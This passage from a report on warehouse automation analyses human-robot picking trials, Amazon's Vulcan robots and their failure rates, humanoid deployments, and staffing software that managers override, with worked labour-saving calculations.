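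People who led the robot picked more correct lines than those who followed it. But TKI Dinalog's summary of the results lists a leading robot as a factor in accuracy, along with previous experience of robots and the system's ease of use. That probably means people made fewer mistakes when they followed, although the summary gives no error rates. If so, the choice is less obvious than it looks from the 8.3% gain alone. For a picker who manages 144 picks an hour, 8.3% is 12 more picks. If correcting a mistake takes as much work as ten picks, a little over one extra mistake an hour would cancel the gain.

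The experiment is also weak evidence about the effect of autonomy itself, because the two arrangements differed in more than who was in charge. Pickers who followed had to look for a different robot at each stop, while pickers who led always had one nearby. Some of the 8.3% difference may come from the time followers spent looking for robots.

The result is compatible with the simulations that favour swarms, because a swarm saves long walks and two aisles offer few of them. Twenty minutes is also too short to show what happens over a shift. Rotterdam School of Management notes that even in the laboratory, the advantage of leading depended on the picker's personality, so a site that put every picker in the lead might slow some of them down.

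### Following trucks in a working warehouse

A simpler machine, an industrial truck that follows the picker along the aisle, has been tested in the field. *Together, we travel* (Koreis, Loske and Klumpp, 2023) studies a retailer's pilot test using records of 2,086,260 visits to storage locations. Pickers used the new truck for 57,239 of those visits, fewer than 3%. The truck cut the time for a picking task by up to 33.57%. A cut of that size would let a picker complete about 50% more tasks in the same time.

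That figure is a maximum, because product weight, pick density and travel distance all weakened the effect. The researchers conclude that the trucks are especially useful for orders with short travel distances.

Koreis and Klumpp (2026), in *Side by Side or "Get Out of My Way!"*, describe such a pilot in more detail, at a German retailer's warehouse that supplies ordinary shops. Most pickers there drove a truck along the aisle and climbed on and off it as they picked. Four newer trucks could follow a walking picker at a suitable distance, using a positioning system and a laser scanner, and stop if something blocked the way. The picker had to take the controls to change aisles.

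The following truck mainly saves the picker from climbing on and off, whereas the AMR in the invented example at the start removes the trip to packing. The goods also differ. Pickers at the German site took about ten products from pallets at each stop and had an average of 76 stops on their list, while an online retailer's picker might take one shirt at a stop. The field studies show that a machine that travels with a picker can save a lot of time in a real warehouse, but they do not test swarms or measure the gain from AMRs in e-commerce.

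### Pickers in one another's way

Few companies replace all their equipment at once, so old and new trucks share the aisles. Koreis and Klumpp studied how much pickers delay one another in these conditions. They chose the aisle where the new trucks were busiest. It was 3.85 metres wide, with 60 pallet positions on each side, and an average of about five people worked there at a time. From February to September 2023, 205 pickers made 490,398 picks in the aisle, 19% of them with a following truck. The average pick took 17.7 seconds.

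The researchers distinguished two kinds of blocking. The first occurs because a truck is about as long as three pallet positions, so a picker who stops at one pallet also blocks the neighbouring ones. Anyone who needs those pallets has to wait or carry the goods farther. The second occurs when a picker blocks the way to pallets farther along the same side of the aisle. The researchers estimated the effect of each kind on the logarithm of the pick time, allowing for the weight and number of the products, the distance, the time of day and differences between pickers.

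| Position of the other picker | Share of picks affected | Extra time with a driven truck | Extra time with a following truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the same or a neighbouring pallet | 37% | 10.3% | 6.5% |
| Farther along the same side | 66% | 6.3% | 4.1% |

Across both types of truck, the first kind of blocking added 9.4% to pick time and the second added 6.0%. Both were so common that together they lengthened the average pick by about 7%, or a little over a second, which is a modest loss for an aisle with so many people in it.

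The following trucks reduced these delays, but that reduction accounts for less than a tenth of their total effect. In the same model, even a pick without any blocking took 30% less time with a following truck than with a driven one. The researchers suggest that pickers hesitate less around a vehicle that moves predictably. This is plausible, but warehouse records cannot show whether anyone hesitated.

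The researchers inferred blocking from records, without observing the aisle, whenever another picker was ahead at an overlapping time. A pick that takes long for some other reason, such as a badly stacked pallet, is more likely to overlap with another picker's, so some of the delay attributed to blocking may have caused the overlap rather than resulted from it. Koreis and Klumpp found similar results when they counted only overlaps of at least three and then five seconds, but a minimum overlap does not remove this problem. The pilot was also not a randomised trial, so the 30% could partly reflect who used the new trucks and on which tasks.

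Adding more following trucks would not necessarily reduce blocking. Koreis and Klumpp cite an earlier field analysis in which the trucks eased congestion when fewer than 20% of the pickers in an aisle used them, particularly when the aisle had two to five pickers. Above that share, the trucks' rigid movements could create bottlenecks, especially in crowded aisles. A trial of two trucks in a busy aisle may therefore not predict how well twenty would work.

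### When extra robots reduce output

AMRs that wait for people cause a different kind of blockage. A robot has to stand still until a picker arrives and finishes loading it, and in a narrow aisle nothing can get past. *CARVS* (Li, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) simulated this with 10 to 100 robots and 50 people, including the packers who unload the robots. Two of the four floor plans came from real warehouses, the larger of which had 78 narrow aisles averaging about 10 metres long.

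The planning software has no information about where the people are or when they will finish. Each time a robot stops for someone, sets off again or receives a new task, the software has one second to replan the routes. If it fails, all the robots stay put for the next second while the people carry on working.

With several existing algorithms, adding robots eventually reduced the number of completed tasks. On the smallest floor plan, two families of algorithms did well at first, but their totals fell sharply once there were more than 60 robots. With 100, they completed no more than a tenth of their best total. On the larger plans they completed almost no tasks. Part of the reason is that planning gets harder as robots are added. More robots mean more possible conflicts and interruptions, and proving that a robot has no way out of a blocked aisle can take longer than finding a route.

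CARVS, the researchers' own algorithm, is designed to avoid plans that the robots cannot carry out. If two robots on their way to pickups block each other, it can swap their tasks. If a robot cannot reach its shelf because another is blocking the aisle, the algorithm sends it to a waiting point where it will not block others. CARVS also gives each empty robot a random first task. A simpler program that always chose the nearest task kept the robots crowded around the packing area, because each one emptied its bins there and was then assigned a task nearby.

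With 100 robots on the smaller floor plan from a real warehouse, CARVS had about 91% fewer planning failures than this simpler program. On the larger floor plan, the checks for blocked routes at least doubled the number of completed tasks, and the random first task added at least another 10%. One rival algorithm rarely ran out of planning time, but it resolved conflicts by swapping robots' destinations, and fewer than 2% of its successful delivery routes on the larger floor plan ended at the right packing station.

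These results are for software under a deliberately heavy load. The researchers repeated every task in real records ten times because the original workload was too easy to show differences between the algorithms. The rule that stops every robot after a planning failure also makes failures very disruptive, and a site with a less strict rule might see less disruption. Some of the other assumptions are optimistic. Each loading or unloading takes exactly 10 seconds, so the simulation leaves out the slow searches that cause knock-on delays. It also assumes that people never block a robot's path, although Koreis and Klumpp's records suggest that people and robots are in one another's way much of the time in a busy aisle.

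## Robotic arms, humanoids and the items left to people

Robotic arms can now do some of the grasping that mobile robots leave to people, and they work at close to human speed on suitable items. How much labour they save depends largely on how long people spend handling exceptions.

### How a robot stows an item

Amazon's workers stow more than 14 billion items a year by hand. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that the company built for this job and installed in a working fulfilment centre. The robot is one half of Vulcan, Amazon's touch-sensing system, and the other half picks items.

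A person first takes each item out of a tote, checks it for damage and holds back anything the robots cannot take, such as liquids. Conveyors carry the accepted items to one of three robots, each with a wall of slots that holds 32 items. Holding items of many shapes and sizes makes a robot more likely to have one that fits a particular gap.

When a pod arrives, four pairs of cameras photograph its bins. A pod may have more than 50 bins, each with elastic bands stretched across it to stop items falling out on the way. Image-recognition models trained to detect items behind the bands outline the items and estimate how far away they are. The software can then compare the items' combined width with the bin's to estimate how much room the robot could make by pushing them together.

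Next, the software chooses an item, a bin and a movement. The simplest movement slides the item into an existing gap and takes about 11 seconds. If there is no gap, the robot may sweep the contents to one side with a thin aluminium plank. This takes about 14 seconds when it works, but it fails more often than the simple slide. The software also has to decide when to swap the pod for another, because each swap takes about 6 seconds. A pod receives eight items on average before it leaves.

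A rotating foam disc turns the chosen item so it will fit, and two paddles close on it. Conveyor belts built into the paddles can feed the item into the bin, so the gripper can stay outside. Meanwhile, a second machine hooks the elastic bands out of the way.

Inside the bin the robot relies on touch. Sensors measure how hard the plank is pushing and how far the contents have moved. If the gap is still too narrow, the robot keeps hold of the item and sends it back to the wall of slots for another try. Otherwise the belts push the item in, and the paddles close behind it. If the paddles cannot close fully, the item is still between them. The robot then photographs the bin again. Ordinary industrial robots lack this sense of touch. In Amazon's announcement of Vulcan, Aaron Parness, a director of applied science at the company, says that when they make unexpected contact, they either make an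 emergency stop or smash through it.

A newer version of the software compares options by their expected effect on the robot's hourly rate:

expected rate = P × (N + 1) / (T + s) + (1 − P) × N / (T + f)

N is the number of items stowed so far and T is the time they took. P is the probability that the next attempt will succeed, and s and f are the times that a success and a failure would take. Models trained on past attempts estimate P, s and f. If recent pods have been nearly full and the rate has dropped, the robot could stow fewer items in the time a failed attempt takes, so it takes more risks.

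### Finding one item and getting hold of it

A picking robot also has to find one item among several. Vulcan's picking arm carries a suction cup and a camera. It uses the camera to locate the item and a good place to hold it, then to check that nothing else comes out with it. Sparrow, Amazon's older arm for individual products, has a simpler task because it takes items only from the top layer of a tote, according to The Robot Report.

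To choose a grip, a robotic arm mostly has to predict which one will hold. The engineers behind Robin, Amazon's parcel-lifting arm, first tried rules such as taking the largest parcel or the highest one. But a large parcel may lie under a small one, and the highest may have only a corner sticking out of the pile. Amazon then trained a model on records of earlier picks to estimate each grip's chance of success. 虎嗅网 reports that in a test during live operation, with about 1.16 million picks for each method, the model raised the success rate from 92.28% to 93.73%. This cut failures by almost a fifth.

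That kind of model ranks grips proposed by simple rules. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) also uses data to improve the proposed grips. Over more than 2 million picks in test cells that resembled Robin's, its method had 20% fewer failures than one that proposed grips by rule. Another Amazon paper, *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025), makes similar predictions for unpackaged products in a pile, using colour and depth images. These predictions have to be fast as well as accurate, because the arm cannot start moving until it has one.

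### Why a fabric bin is harder than a conveyor

A typical bin in one of Amazon's fabric pods holds between two and eight items, according to *Vulcan Pick*, the company's paper on its picking robot. Some items hide others, and the pod's metal frame blocks part of the view. The arm can reach in only from the front.

In 4.8% of stows, the machine that opens the bands failed to clear them completely. The robot continued anyway, because 60% of those attempts still succeeded and stopping would have saved only a few seconds. In the others, a band could catch the item and fling it back out, which accounted for 19% of the drops.

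Camera images are also a poor guide to how far items will squash. Using images alone, the stowing robot underestimated the available space by 36 millimetres on average. After it had pushed against a bin's contents, its later estimates for that bin were right on average, although individual estimates still varied by more than 3 centimetres.

Touch sensing works less well with soft goods because they absorb the force the sensors should measure. Hudson and colleagues describe a soft toy in a plastic bag that caught on the edge of a bin, bent downwards and slid out without the robot detecting a problem. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) reports a related problem from a Siemens project in which a robot put filled bags into packages. People shake such a bag to settle its contents and then curl it to fit. The robot's AI model had no memory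 of its previous actions, which made repeated movements like shaking difficult. Operators could not demonstrate either movement consistently by remote control. The team changed the procedure to avoid both movements.

Unfamiliar items are a problem because a single Amazon warehouse may hold more than a million different products, and new ones arrive all the time. The robot has only their approximate sizes and weights, and no advance information about their stiffness. Familiar shapes can also cause problems. When the robot pushes a book into a bin, the pages may catch on the next item and fold back. This kind of accident caused 14% of all the damage.

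Amazon used to run a public contest for picking robots, and in 2015 the organisers packed the bins lightly, with objects side by side, according to *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016). The 2016 winner could stow about 100 items an hour, against 400 for a person, and its builders wrote in *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) that picking varied objects from cluttered spaces was still an unsolved problem. Speed is now much less of an obstacle, but robots still struggle with the variety of products. Li and colleagues, who designed the CARVS routing algorithm, explain that people do the picking and packing in the warehouses they modelled because current grippers cannot handle every product reliably.

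### Success rates and speed

Hudson and colleagues analysed 100,000 stowing attempts, with human observers checking the result of each one.

| Movement | Share of attempts | Item stowed | Not stowed, robot kept the item | Item dropped, damaged or badly placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into an existing gap | 80% | 90.7% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| After pushing the contents aside | 20% | 66.7% | 23.7% | 9.7% |
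| All attempts | 100% | 85.9% | 9.3% | 4.8% |

Most of the errors in the last column were drops. The robot damaged something in only 0.24% of attempts, and items hitting the floor caused more than a quarter of that damage. Based on the average duration of each kind of attempt, the robot spent about a fifth of its working time on failed attempts.

In March 2025, the robots stowed 224 items an hour and people on the same floor stowed 243, so the robots were about 8% slower. However, Inbound Logistics (2025) reported that Vulcan was slightly faster than the average person at stowing, citing Amazon and an interview Parness gave to *IEEE Spectrum* that May. The newer software could explain part of the difference. In a trial at one station, it raised the rate from 308 to 326 items an hour, or about 6%, which the paper rounds to 7%. A 7% gain on the March figure would give 240, just short of the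 human rate. The trial's rates were much higher than the monthly average, presumably because the average includes more stoppages.

The comparison somewhat favours the robots, because a person had already removed the items the robots could not take. That person's time also counts as labour. If one worker feeds three robots that each stow 224 items an hour, 672 items take one hour of that worker's time, whereas a person stowing by hand would need almost three hours. If the robots failed as often as in the 100,000 attempts, they would also make about 38 errors in that hour. Assuming, for illustration, that each error takes 40 seconds to fix, this would add 25 minutes of work. The total would still be about half the labour of stowing by hand, not counting the technicians' time.

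Amazon designed the stowing robot to handle 80% of the items in a warehouse at 300 an hour. In May 2025, Amazon said that Vulcan could pick and stow about 75% of the types of items Amazon stores, at speeds comparable to those of its staff. That figure is a share of item types, not of the work, so people would handle much more than a quarter of the items if the remaining types included many bestsellers.

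The published results for picking are weaker. 虎嗅网 gives figures from *Vulcan Pick* for January to March 2025, early in the robot's deployment. The software sent the robots 6,561 requests that it had already screened for suitability. The robots tried to pull out the item in 5,157 cases and succeeded in 4,690, which is 90.9% of attempts but only 71.5% of requests. In 19.4% of requests, the robot left the pick to a person because it either could not deal with the bands or could not find a safe way to take the item.

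Amazon uses Vulcan mainly for the top rows of the pods and for bins just above the floor. People are slow in those places, so the robot is useful there even though it is no faster than a person on average. Hudson and colleagues estimate that leaving only the top rows to robots would raise the human stowing rate by 4.5%. The first sites were Spokane, Washington, and Hamburg. Leonida (2025), in *Amazon’s Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment*, reported that the Spokane trial was growing from six robots to 30. In October 2026, Amazon's Scott Dresser expected wider use of Vulcan in 2027.

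### How exceptions eat into the saving

In a hypothetical example, a worker handles 1,000 items at 12 seconds each, which takes 200 minutes. If a robotic arm attempts 750 of them, the worker still needs 50 minutes for the other 250, plus 40 seconds for each of the arm's failures.

| Arm's failure rate | Human time on failures | Total human time | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 minutes | 75 minutes | 62.5% |
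| 20% | 100 minutes | 150 minutes | 25% |
| 30% | 150 minutes | 200 minutes | None |

If h is the time an item takes by hand and c is the human time that each failure costs, then:

saving = share attempted × (1 − failure rate × c / h)

The arm breaks even at a failure rate of h / c, which is 12 / 40, or 30%. This rate does not depend on how many items the arm attempts, so giving more work to an arm that fails more than 30% of the time does not help.

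The same limit is a useful test for each type of item. If the arm also attempts 100 harder items and fails on half of them, the 50 failures take the worker 2,000 seconds, while handling all 100 by hand would have taken 1,200. The arm now attempts 85% of the items instead of 75%, but people have more work than before, so a high share of eligible items is not necessarily a good sign.

The items an arm leaves to people may also take longer to pick by hand. If the 250 excluded items take 18 seconds each and the other 750 take 10, the total by hand is still 200 minutes. But at a 5% failure rate the arm now saves only 50% of the human time instead of 62.5%, and it breaks even at a failure rate of 25%. Using the arm for top rows has the opposite effect, because it takes over picks that are slow for people.

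Vulcan's early picking results show that the human time a robot saves depends heavily on how long people spend dealing with its failures. Of the requests that reached the robot, 28.5% ended without a successful pick. If a person takes 12 seconds for a normal pick and 40 seconds to deal with a failure, as in the example, the robot would have saved only 5% of the human time on those requests. However, in about two thirds of the unsuccessful cases, the robot gave up before trying to pull the item out, so a person could pick it normally with no mess to clear up. If every failure took a person only the usual 12 seconds, the saving would have been 71.5%.

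Even when the arm refuses a request early, a mobile robot has to take the pod to a human station. The researchers warn that these extra trips may add to congestion, and recommend better screening so that fewer unsuitable requests reach the arm. When a stowing robot fails but keeps hold of the item, only robot time is lost. A person has to deal with drops and damage, so Hudson and colleagues say that reducing them matters disproportionately as Amazon installs more robots.

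Short trials provide little information about failure rates in this range. *Cortex 2.0* (2026), a paper on AI models for industrial robots, describes a test in which an arm moves items from one bin to another. In crowded bins, arms that only react to what is in front of them may hit things, get stuck trying to regrip an item or drop it out of reach. Each score is an average of 16 trials. Even an arm that succeeded in all 16 could plausibly have a true failure rate of up to 17%, which would reduce the saving in the first example from 75% to about 32%.

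### Why Amazon dropped Blue Jay

Blue Jay, the multi-armed system Amazon announced in October 2025, hung from the ceiling and was meant for same-day delivery sites. Amazon was testing it in South Carolina. The company said it had developed the robot in about a year and credited AI advances for the speed, according to TechBriefly's *Amazon shuts down Blue Jay warehouse robotics project after six months* (2026).

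Amazon stopped using its Blue Jay robot in January 2026 and moved the staff to other projects. Sen (2026), in *Amazon Abandons Blue Jay Warehouse Robot In Less Than Six Months*, cites a Business Insider report that attributed the decision to high costs, complicated manufacturing and implementation problems. "Implementation problems" is vague, so it is unclear whether the arms handled goods badly or handled them well but cost too much. An Amazon spokesperson described Blue Jay as a prototype, though TechBriefly notes that the original announcement did not make this clear. Amazon says it will keep using the underlying technology.

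### Humanoids

Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people, so in principle they could work in aisles and at stations built for people, without the warehouse having to rebuild around them. In November 2025, Amazon's chief roboticist, Tye Brady, called humanoids "a bit of doing technology for technology's sake", as Space Daily reported, and argued that engineers should start with the problem and choose a form to suit it. Patrick Kelleher, chief executive of the logistics company GXO, told Fortune that businesses need better robot hands more than athletic humanoids (Brady, 2026, *Better robot hands, not Olympic-level humanoids, are what businesses really need*).

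GXO, which runs warehouses for other companies, has one of the longest records of using humanoids. Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 totes at GXO's site in Flowery Branch, Georgia, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026). Digit has done sustained work outside staged demonstrations, but that work is carrying. A tote has a standard shape and can have handles in a known place, so moving one avoids most of the difficulties of picking items from a crowded bin. GXO began using Digit in 2023, so 100,000 totes would average roughly 100 a day, although the robots may have been idle for much of that time. The total does not measure how often people had to step in.

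GXO plans to use Digit at two more sites, in North Carolina and Tennessee, from early 2027. Agility's order book is much larger than its current business. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment blog's analysis of Agility's stock-market filing, found revenue of only $174,362 for the first half of 2026, none of it from selling robots. Agility had commitments for nine sites but only three robots at its main customer. A $300 million order for 1,000 robots, to be shipped in 2027, came from a single buyer with ties to the company, which makes it weaker evidence of demand than an order from an unconnected warehouse operator.

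In November 2026, GXO signed a letter of intent with another manufacturer, Apptronik, for up to 1,000 of its Apollo humanoids over four years. Even 1,000 robots would be few compared with GXO's 150,000 employees. The plan depends on successful trials (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). GXO would rent the robots, and the first would arrive in late 2027 at the earliest.

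Apollo has reached 96% of the human benchmark for efficiency in tests of tasks such as assembling kits of parts, according to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). This is promising, but the figure is not a success rate, and a robot that works almost as fast as a person can save little labour if it often needs help. Kelleher has acknowledged that humanoids have not yet produced a clear return on investment.

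Many humanoids do no industrial work. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that buyers installed about 20,000 worldwide in 2025 but that only a few thousand were working. Nexithon Technologies reports that most of the others were for entertainment.

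## Software that assigns people to tasks, and when people override it

People still work in many parts of warehouses that use robots, and the amount of work in each part changes during a shift. Managers have usually relied on experience to decide who works where. Amazon has been testing software that recommends moving workers from one area to another. Some managers have rejected its advice, and the company has drawn up plans to limit how far they can depart from it.

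### How software finds a move

Staffing software works in a loop. It forecasts how many items will reach each area, adds the items already waiting there and calculates how many people the area needs. It then compares that number with the people present, recommends moves and checks the results in the next round. The central calculation is:

people needed = (items waiting + items expected) / items one person can handle in the period

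The table shows one round of the loop at an invented warehouse, planning for the next hour.

| Area | Items waiting | Items expected | Items per person | People needed | People present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 400 | 2,800 | 100 | 32 | 36 |
| Packing | 900 | 3,000 | 130 | 30 | 26 |

The software recommends moving four people from picking to packing. If they stayed, the packers would end the hour with 520 items still waiting, while the pickers would run out of work. Even if each of the four lost ten minutes walking over and logging in, the move would cut the packing backlog to about 87 items.

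The time lost in changing jobs matters more when a lull is short. If a conveyor stops for three minutes and leaves four packers idle, 12 minutes of labour are lost. If moving to another area takes ten minutes each way, sending them there and back uses 80 minutes of labour. The move is worthwhile only if the lull lasts more than 20 minutes, so software that recalculates every few minutes needs a rule for ignoring brief changes.

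### Full Facility Load Balancing

Amazon uses software called Full Facility Load Balancing (FFLB) in warehouses that have robots. Business Insider described it in June 2026 from internal planning documents. According to an AI news digest's summary of that report, the software forecasts package volumes, recalculates staffing needs about every three minutes and recommends moving people between roles.

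Amazon's planners projected that FFLB could save nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. The company says both figures are inaccurate and came from hypothetical models, not real productivity, as the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks reported in *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026).

The two figures imply a saving of about $28 per hour, a plausible cost for wages and benefits, so the planners probably counted only labour. About 3,500 full-time employees work seven million hours in a year, and Kent has roughly that many workers. Spread over 50 warehouses of Kent's size, the saving would be 2% of their labour. A gain that small would be hard to detect in a short pilot, and it could disappear if changing jobs took a few minutes longer than the planners assumed.

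FFLB is one of several such tools. DOPLERS calculates staffing plans, and Right Link Station automatically records when people in support roles check in, according to 凤凰网. Amazon planned to extend its staffing systems to dozens of fulfilment and sorting centres in North America. Rallies' *Amazon Pilots Load Balancing to Cut 7 Million Annual Warehouse Labor Hours*, an item on an investment news feed, describes a plan to install FFLB in a whole class of robotic warehouses by the end of the year. Amazon has said only that it is testing the technology at a few US sites and may change its plans.

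Project Eluna, Amazon's AI adviser for site managers, has a similar purpose. Amazon designed it to act with some autonomy, using past and live building-wide data to predict bottlenecks and recommend responses. Managers can also ask it questions, such as where to move people. Greenawalt presents this as relief for managers who now watch dozens of dashboards while dealing with breakdowns. Amazon planned to pilot Eluna at a fulfilment centre in Tennessee during the 2025 holiday season, starting with sorting. The announcement came before the pilot, so it contains no results.

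### Why managers overrode the software

In July 2026, Business Insider reported, based on internal documents and Slack messages, that some Amazon managers were ignoring the staffing software, asking engineers to turn off its automatic controls or finding ways around it. Soon after Amazon first tested making the software's recommendations binding, one manager asked for enforcement to be turned off at once and promised to explain later. 凤凰网 reports that a product manager suspended it within minutes.

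Several managers said the software lacked information they had on the warehouse floor. It recommended staffing cuts after brief dips in volume, as in the conveyor example, and took people away from urgent work. One manager said automatic staffing changes had left packages circulating through the building that workers should have processed the first time. Because of faults in the controls, managers also could not reassign idle workers, and workers could not take new tasks while systems synchronised.

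Another manager asked whether the software took into account that a tall, heavy man was much better at a task called "chasing" than a small woman of 67. The formula above ignores such differences because it uses one rate for everybody in an area. Software could use individual predictions instead, as the simulated method for matching pickers to orders did. But the manager's belief might be a prejudice about age and size, and the two workers' past output would be better evidence.

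Some managers wanted to keep more people in their own areas, either to protect output or because they thought the recommended number was too low. Amazon acknowledged in internal documents that some sites had overstaffed areas and that some had hidden hours by editing time records. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* also describes managers using loopholes to add staff hours.

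Hidden hours can make the software's later advice worse. Suppose 33 packers handle 3,900 items in an hour, but the records show only 30 packers. Each person packed about 118 items, but the software calculates 130. The next time 3,900 items arrive, it recommends 30 people, which is three too few. The manager then has a good reason to override it, and perhaps to hide the extra hours again.

A manager who keeps a few spare people is safer if volume suddenly rises, but leaves another area with fewer workers. BloombergQuint counted 110 salaried managers at Kent, about one for every 32 workers, and a program that balances staffing across the whole building makes decisions that affect many of their areas. *The Algorithm and the Org Chart* sets out a general theory of this conflict, in which an algorithm works best when it can consider decisions that an organisation has divided among several roles.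 But the managers still answer for their own areas, so they may take the blame for a shortage that the software created.

Amazon's planners concluded that recommendations were necessary but not enough to change managers' behaviour. They proposed to track manual changes and then restrict them, and "fewer manual interventions" became a measure of success for 2026. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes a planning document that reads, "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026."

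A company spokesperson called the story's premise wrong and said that managers still make the final staffing decisions. Amazon said that the quotations came from an early planning document, and that the Slack channel had only a few managers and existed to collect criticism of the pilot. The channel is therefore weak evidence of how common the problems were, since people use such a channel mainly when something goes wrong. Amazon's response does not account for the plan for enforcement, although the company may have changed that plan since.

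### Packers who chose a different box

Amazon's planners treated overrides mainly as behaviour to restrict. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, changed the recommendations instead. They worked with the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which used an algorithm to decide which items packers should put in which box, and in what order, to waste as little space as possible.

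Packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. About three quarters of the changes were to a larger box, and packing then took about 50% longer, according to lecture slides that summarise the study (Imdahl, 2023, *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making*). A packer might try to fit several awkward items into the recommended box, then start again with a bigger one.

Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why packers depart from the instructions. In an information deviation, the packer has information the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. For instance, the packer may notice that a coat will fold into a smaller box. In a complexity deviation, the packer is unable or unwilling to follow the instructions exactly, even if they would work in principle.

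The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box. For those packages, the new algorithm recommended a larger box from the start. The experiment ran from 27 August to 9 September 2018 and involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to the Kellogg School's entry for the paper. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm, so differences in skill between packers are unlikely to explain the result.

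Among packages the model had flagged, the new algorithm reduced the rate at which workers switched to larger boxes from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%. Most packages were not flagged because they needed no adjustment. The researchers estimated that the new algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year. Miller (2020) explains in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that larger boxes may cost more, but the saving from fewer delays is greater.

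The drop in switching probably accounts for only part of the time saved. If every switch added 50% to packing time, a fall in the switching rate from 29.5% to 23.8% would reduce the average by about 2.5%. This estimate is rough because the 50% figure is not specific to the flagged packages. Some of the remaining saving may have come from packers who would have squeezed everything into the small box and now had an easier job. If so, the old instructions also slowed packers who followed them, which a count of overrides would not show.

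Amazon could adapt its staffing software in the same way. If managers regularly keep two more people than the software recommends before a busy period, it could plan for the extra two. But managers benefit from having spare staff, whereas packers gain little from using an unnecessarily large box. Managers who learned that the software allowed for their extra people might therefore keep even more.

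### Who workers think is assigning the tasks

How people respond to software may also depend on what they believe about it. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, tested this with pickers at an Alibaba warehouse. According to Olin Business School (2021), the researchers randomly divided 50 workers into two groups for a 15-day experiment in 2019. One group understood that an algorithm assigned their pick lists, and the other understood that a person did.

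The pickers considered the algorithm fairer. Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* reports that those who received tasks from it were 15.56% to 17.86% more efficient. Bai attributes the gain to this sense of fairness. A picker may suspect favouritism in a long list from a supervisor but see the same list from an algorithm as impartial. The experiment did not show that algorithms choose better tasks, since the process was only "seemingly driven by an algorithm", according to the researchers quoted in UCLA Anderson Review.

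Fifty people is a small sample for such a large effect. If pickers' normal speeds had a standard deviation of 20%, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 6% between two groups of 25, about a third of the reported gap. Bai and colleagues also found that the effects lasted beyond the first day, and they replicated the main results with different warehouse workers. In online experiments, Americans also judged algorithmic assignment to be fairer, although those experiments could not measure the effect on picking speed.

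An effect of this size could distort a company's evaluation of staffing software. If output rose by 16% after an algorithm took over from supervisors, managers might attribute the increase to better assignments when workers were responding to the change in who seemed to be in charge.

Other research suggests that workers may also respond badly to AI. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, a field experiment on performance feedback, found that AI raised productivity by improving the feedback, but that telling employees it came from AI lowered their productivity. The review of earlier work in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) links gains under AI management to workers who value its consistency, particularly if they expect human managers to be biased. That could explain the Alibaba result. Managers at Amazon may have reacted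 so differently partly because the software took decisions away from them, whereas the Alibaba pickers had never decided how to divide the work.

Both Alibaba experiments predate current AI. The box program predicted one narrow choice, and the pickers could not ask the algorithm why it gave them a particular list. A system like Eluna can answer questions in ordinary language. Its answers might persuade managers to accept good advice, but a fluent explanation could also make them more likely to accept bad advice.

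### When an override adds information

An override is useful when a person knows something relevant that the software doesn't, such as that a lorry has arrived early. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at a large retailer could improve a model's forecasts when past data were limited or uncertainty was high, but that pressure from other people and conflicting incentives could make their changes harmful. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on automatic stock ordering, store managers kept postponing orders that the software recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. They did this so regularly that it looks more like habit than a use of local knowledge.

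Warehouse records could test most of the reasons that Amazon's managers gave.

| Manager's reason | Evidence for the override | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The drop in volume is temporary | Volume recovers before a worker could move and return | Volume stays low for the rest of the hour |
| The work here is urgent | Packages would have missed their departure | Nothing was close to its deadline |
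| This person suits the job | Past output is higher here than elsewhere | Past output is about the same |
| The area needs more people | The backlog grows with the recommended number | The extra people have little to do |

To make these checks, a company would have to save each recommendation, the manager's change and the reason given at the time, along with later volumes and backlogs. It would also need accurate records of who worked where, because hidden hours would distort the checks as well as the software's estimates.

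The direction of the overrides also helps explain them. Managers who have better information than the software should sometimes release more people than it requests. If their overrides only ever keep extra people, they may be protecting their own areas. But the software could also be consistently recommending too few people, perhaps because it overestimates output per person, and then the managers would be right to keep more.

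An override also has to be worth the time it takes. Imdahl's slides include a method for deciding which recommendations a person should review. Adapted to staffing, a manager's change is worthwhile on average if its chance of being an improvement is greater than:

(cost of a bad change + cost of the manager's time) / (value of a good change + cost of a bad change)

If a good change saves 40 minutes of labour, a bad one wastes 20 and each decision takes five, changes save labour overall when more than 25 / 60, or about 42%, of them are good. Managers can therefore be wrong more often than right and still save labour, provided their mistakes waste little of it.

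But someone who reviews recommendations also spends time on those that need no change. In the study of order planning that Imdahl describes, software handled more than 70% of orders automatically. Planners changed 5.9% of the rest, and 47% of those changes were improvements. They therefore reviewed about 36 orders for each one they improved. Reviewing a staffing recommendation every three minutes could be a poor use of a manager's time even if most of the overrides were sensible.

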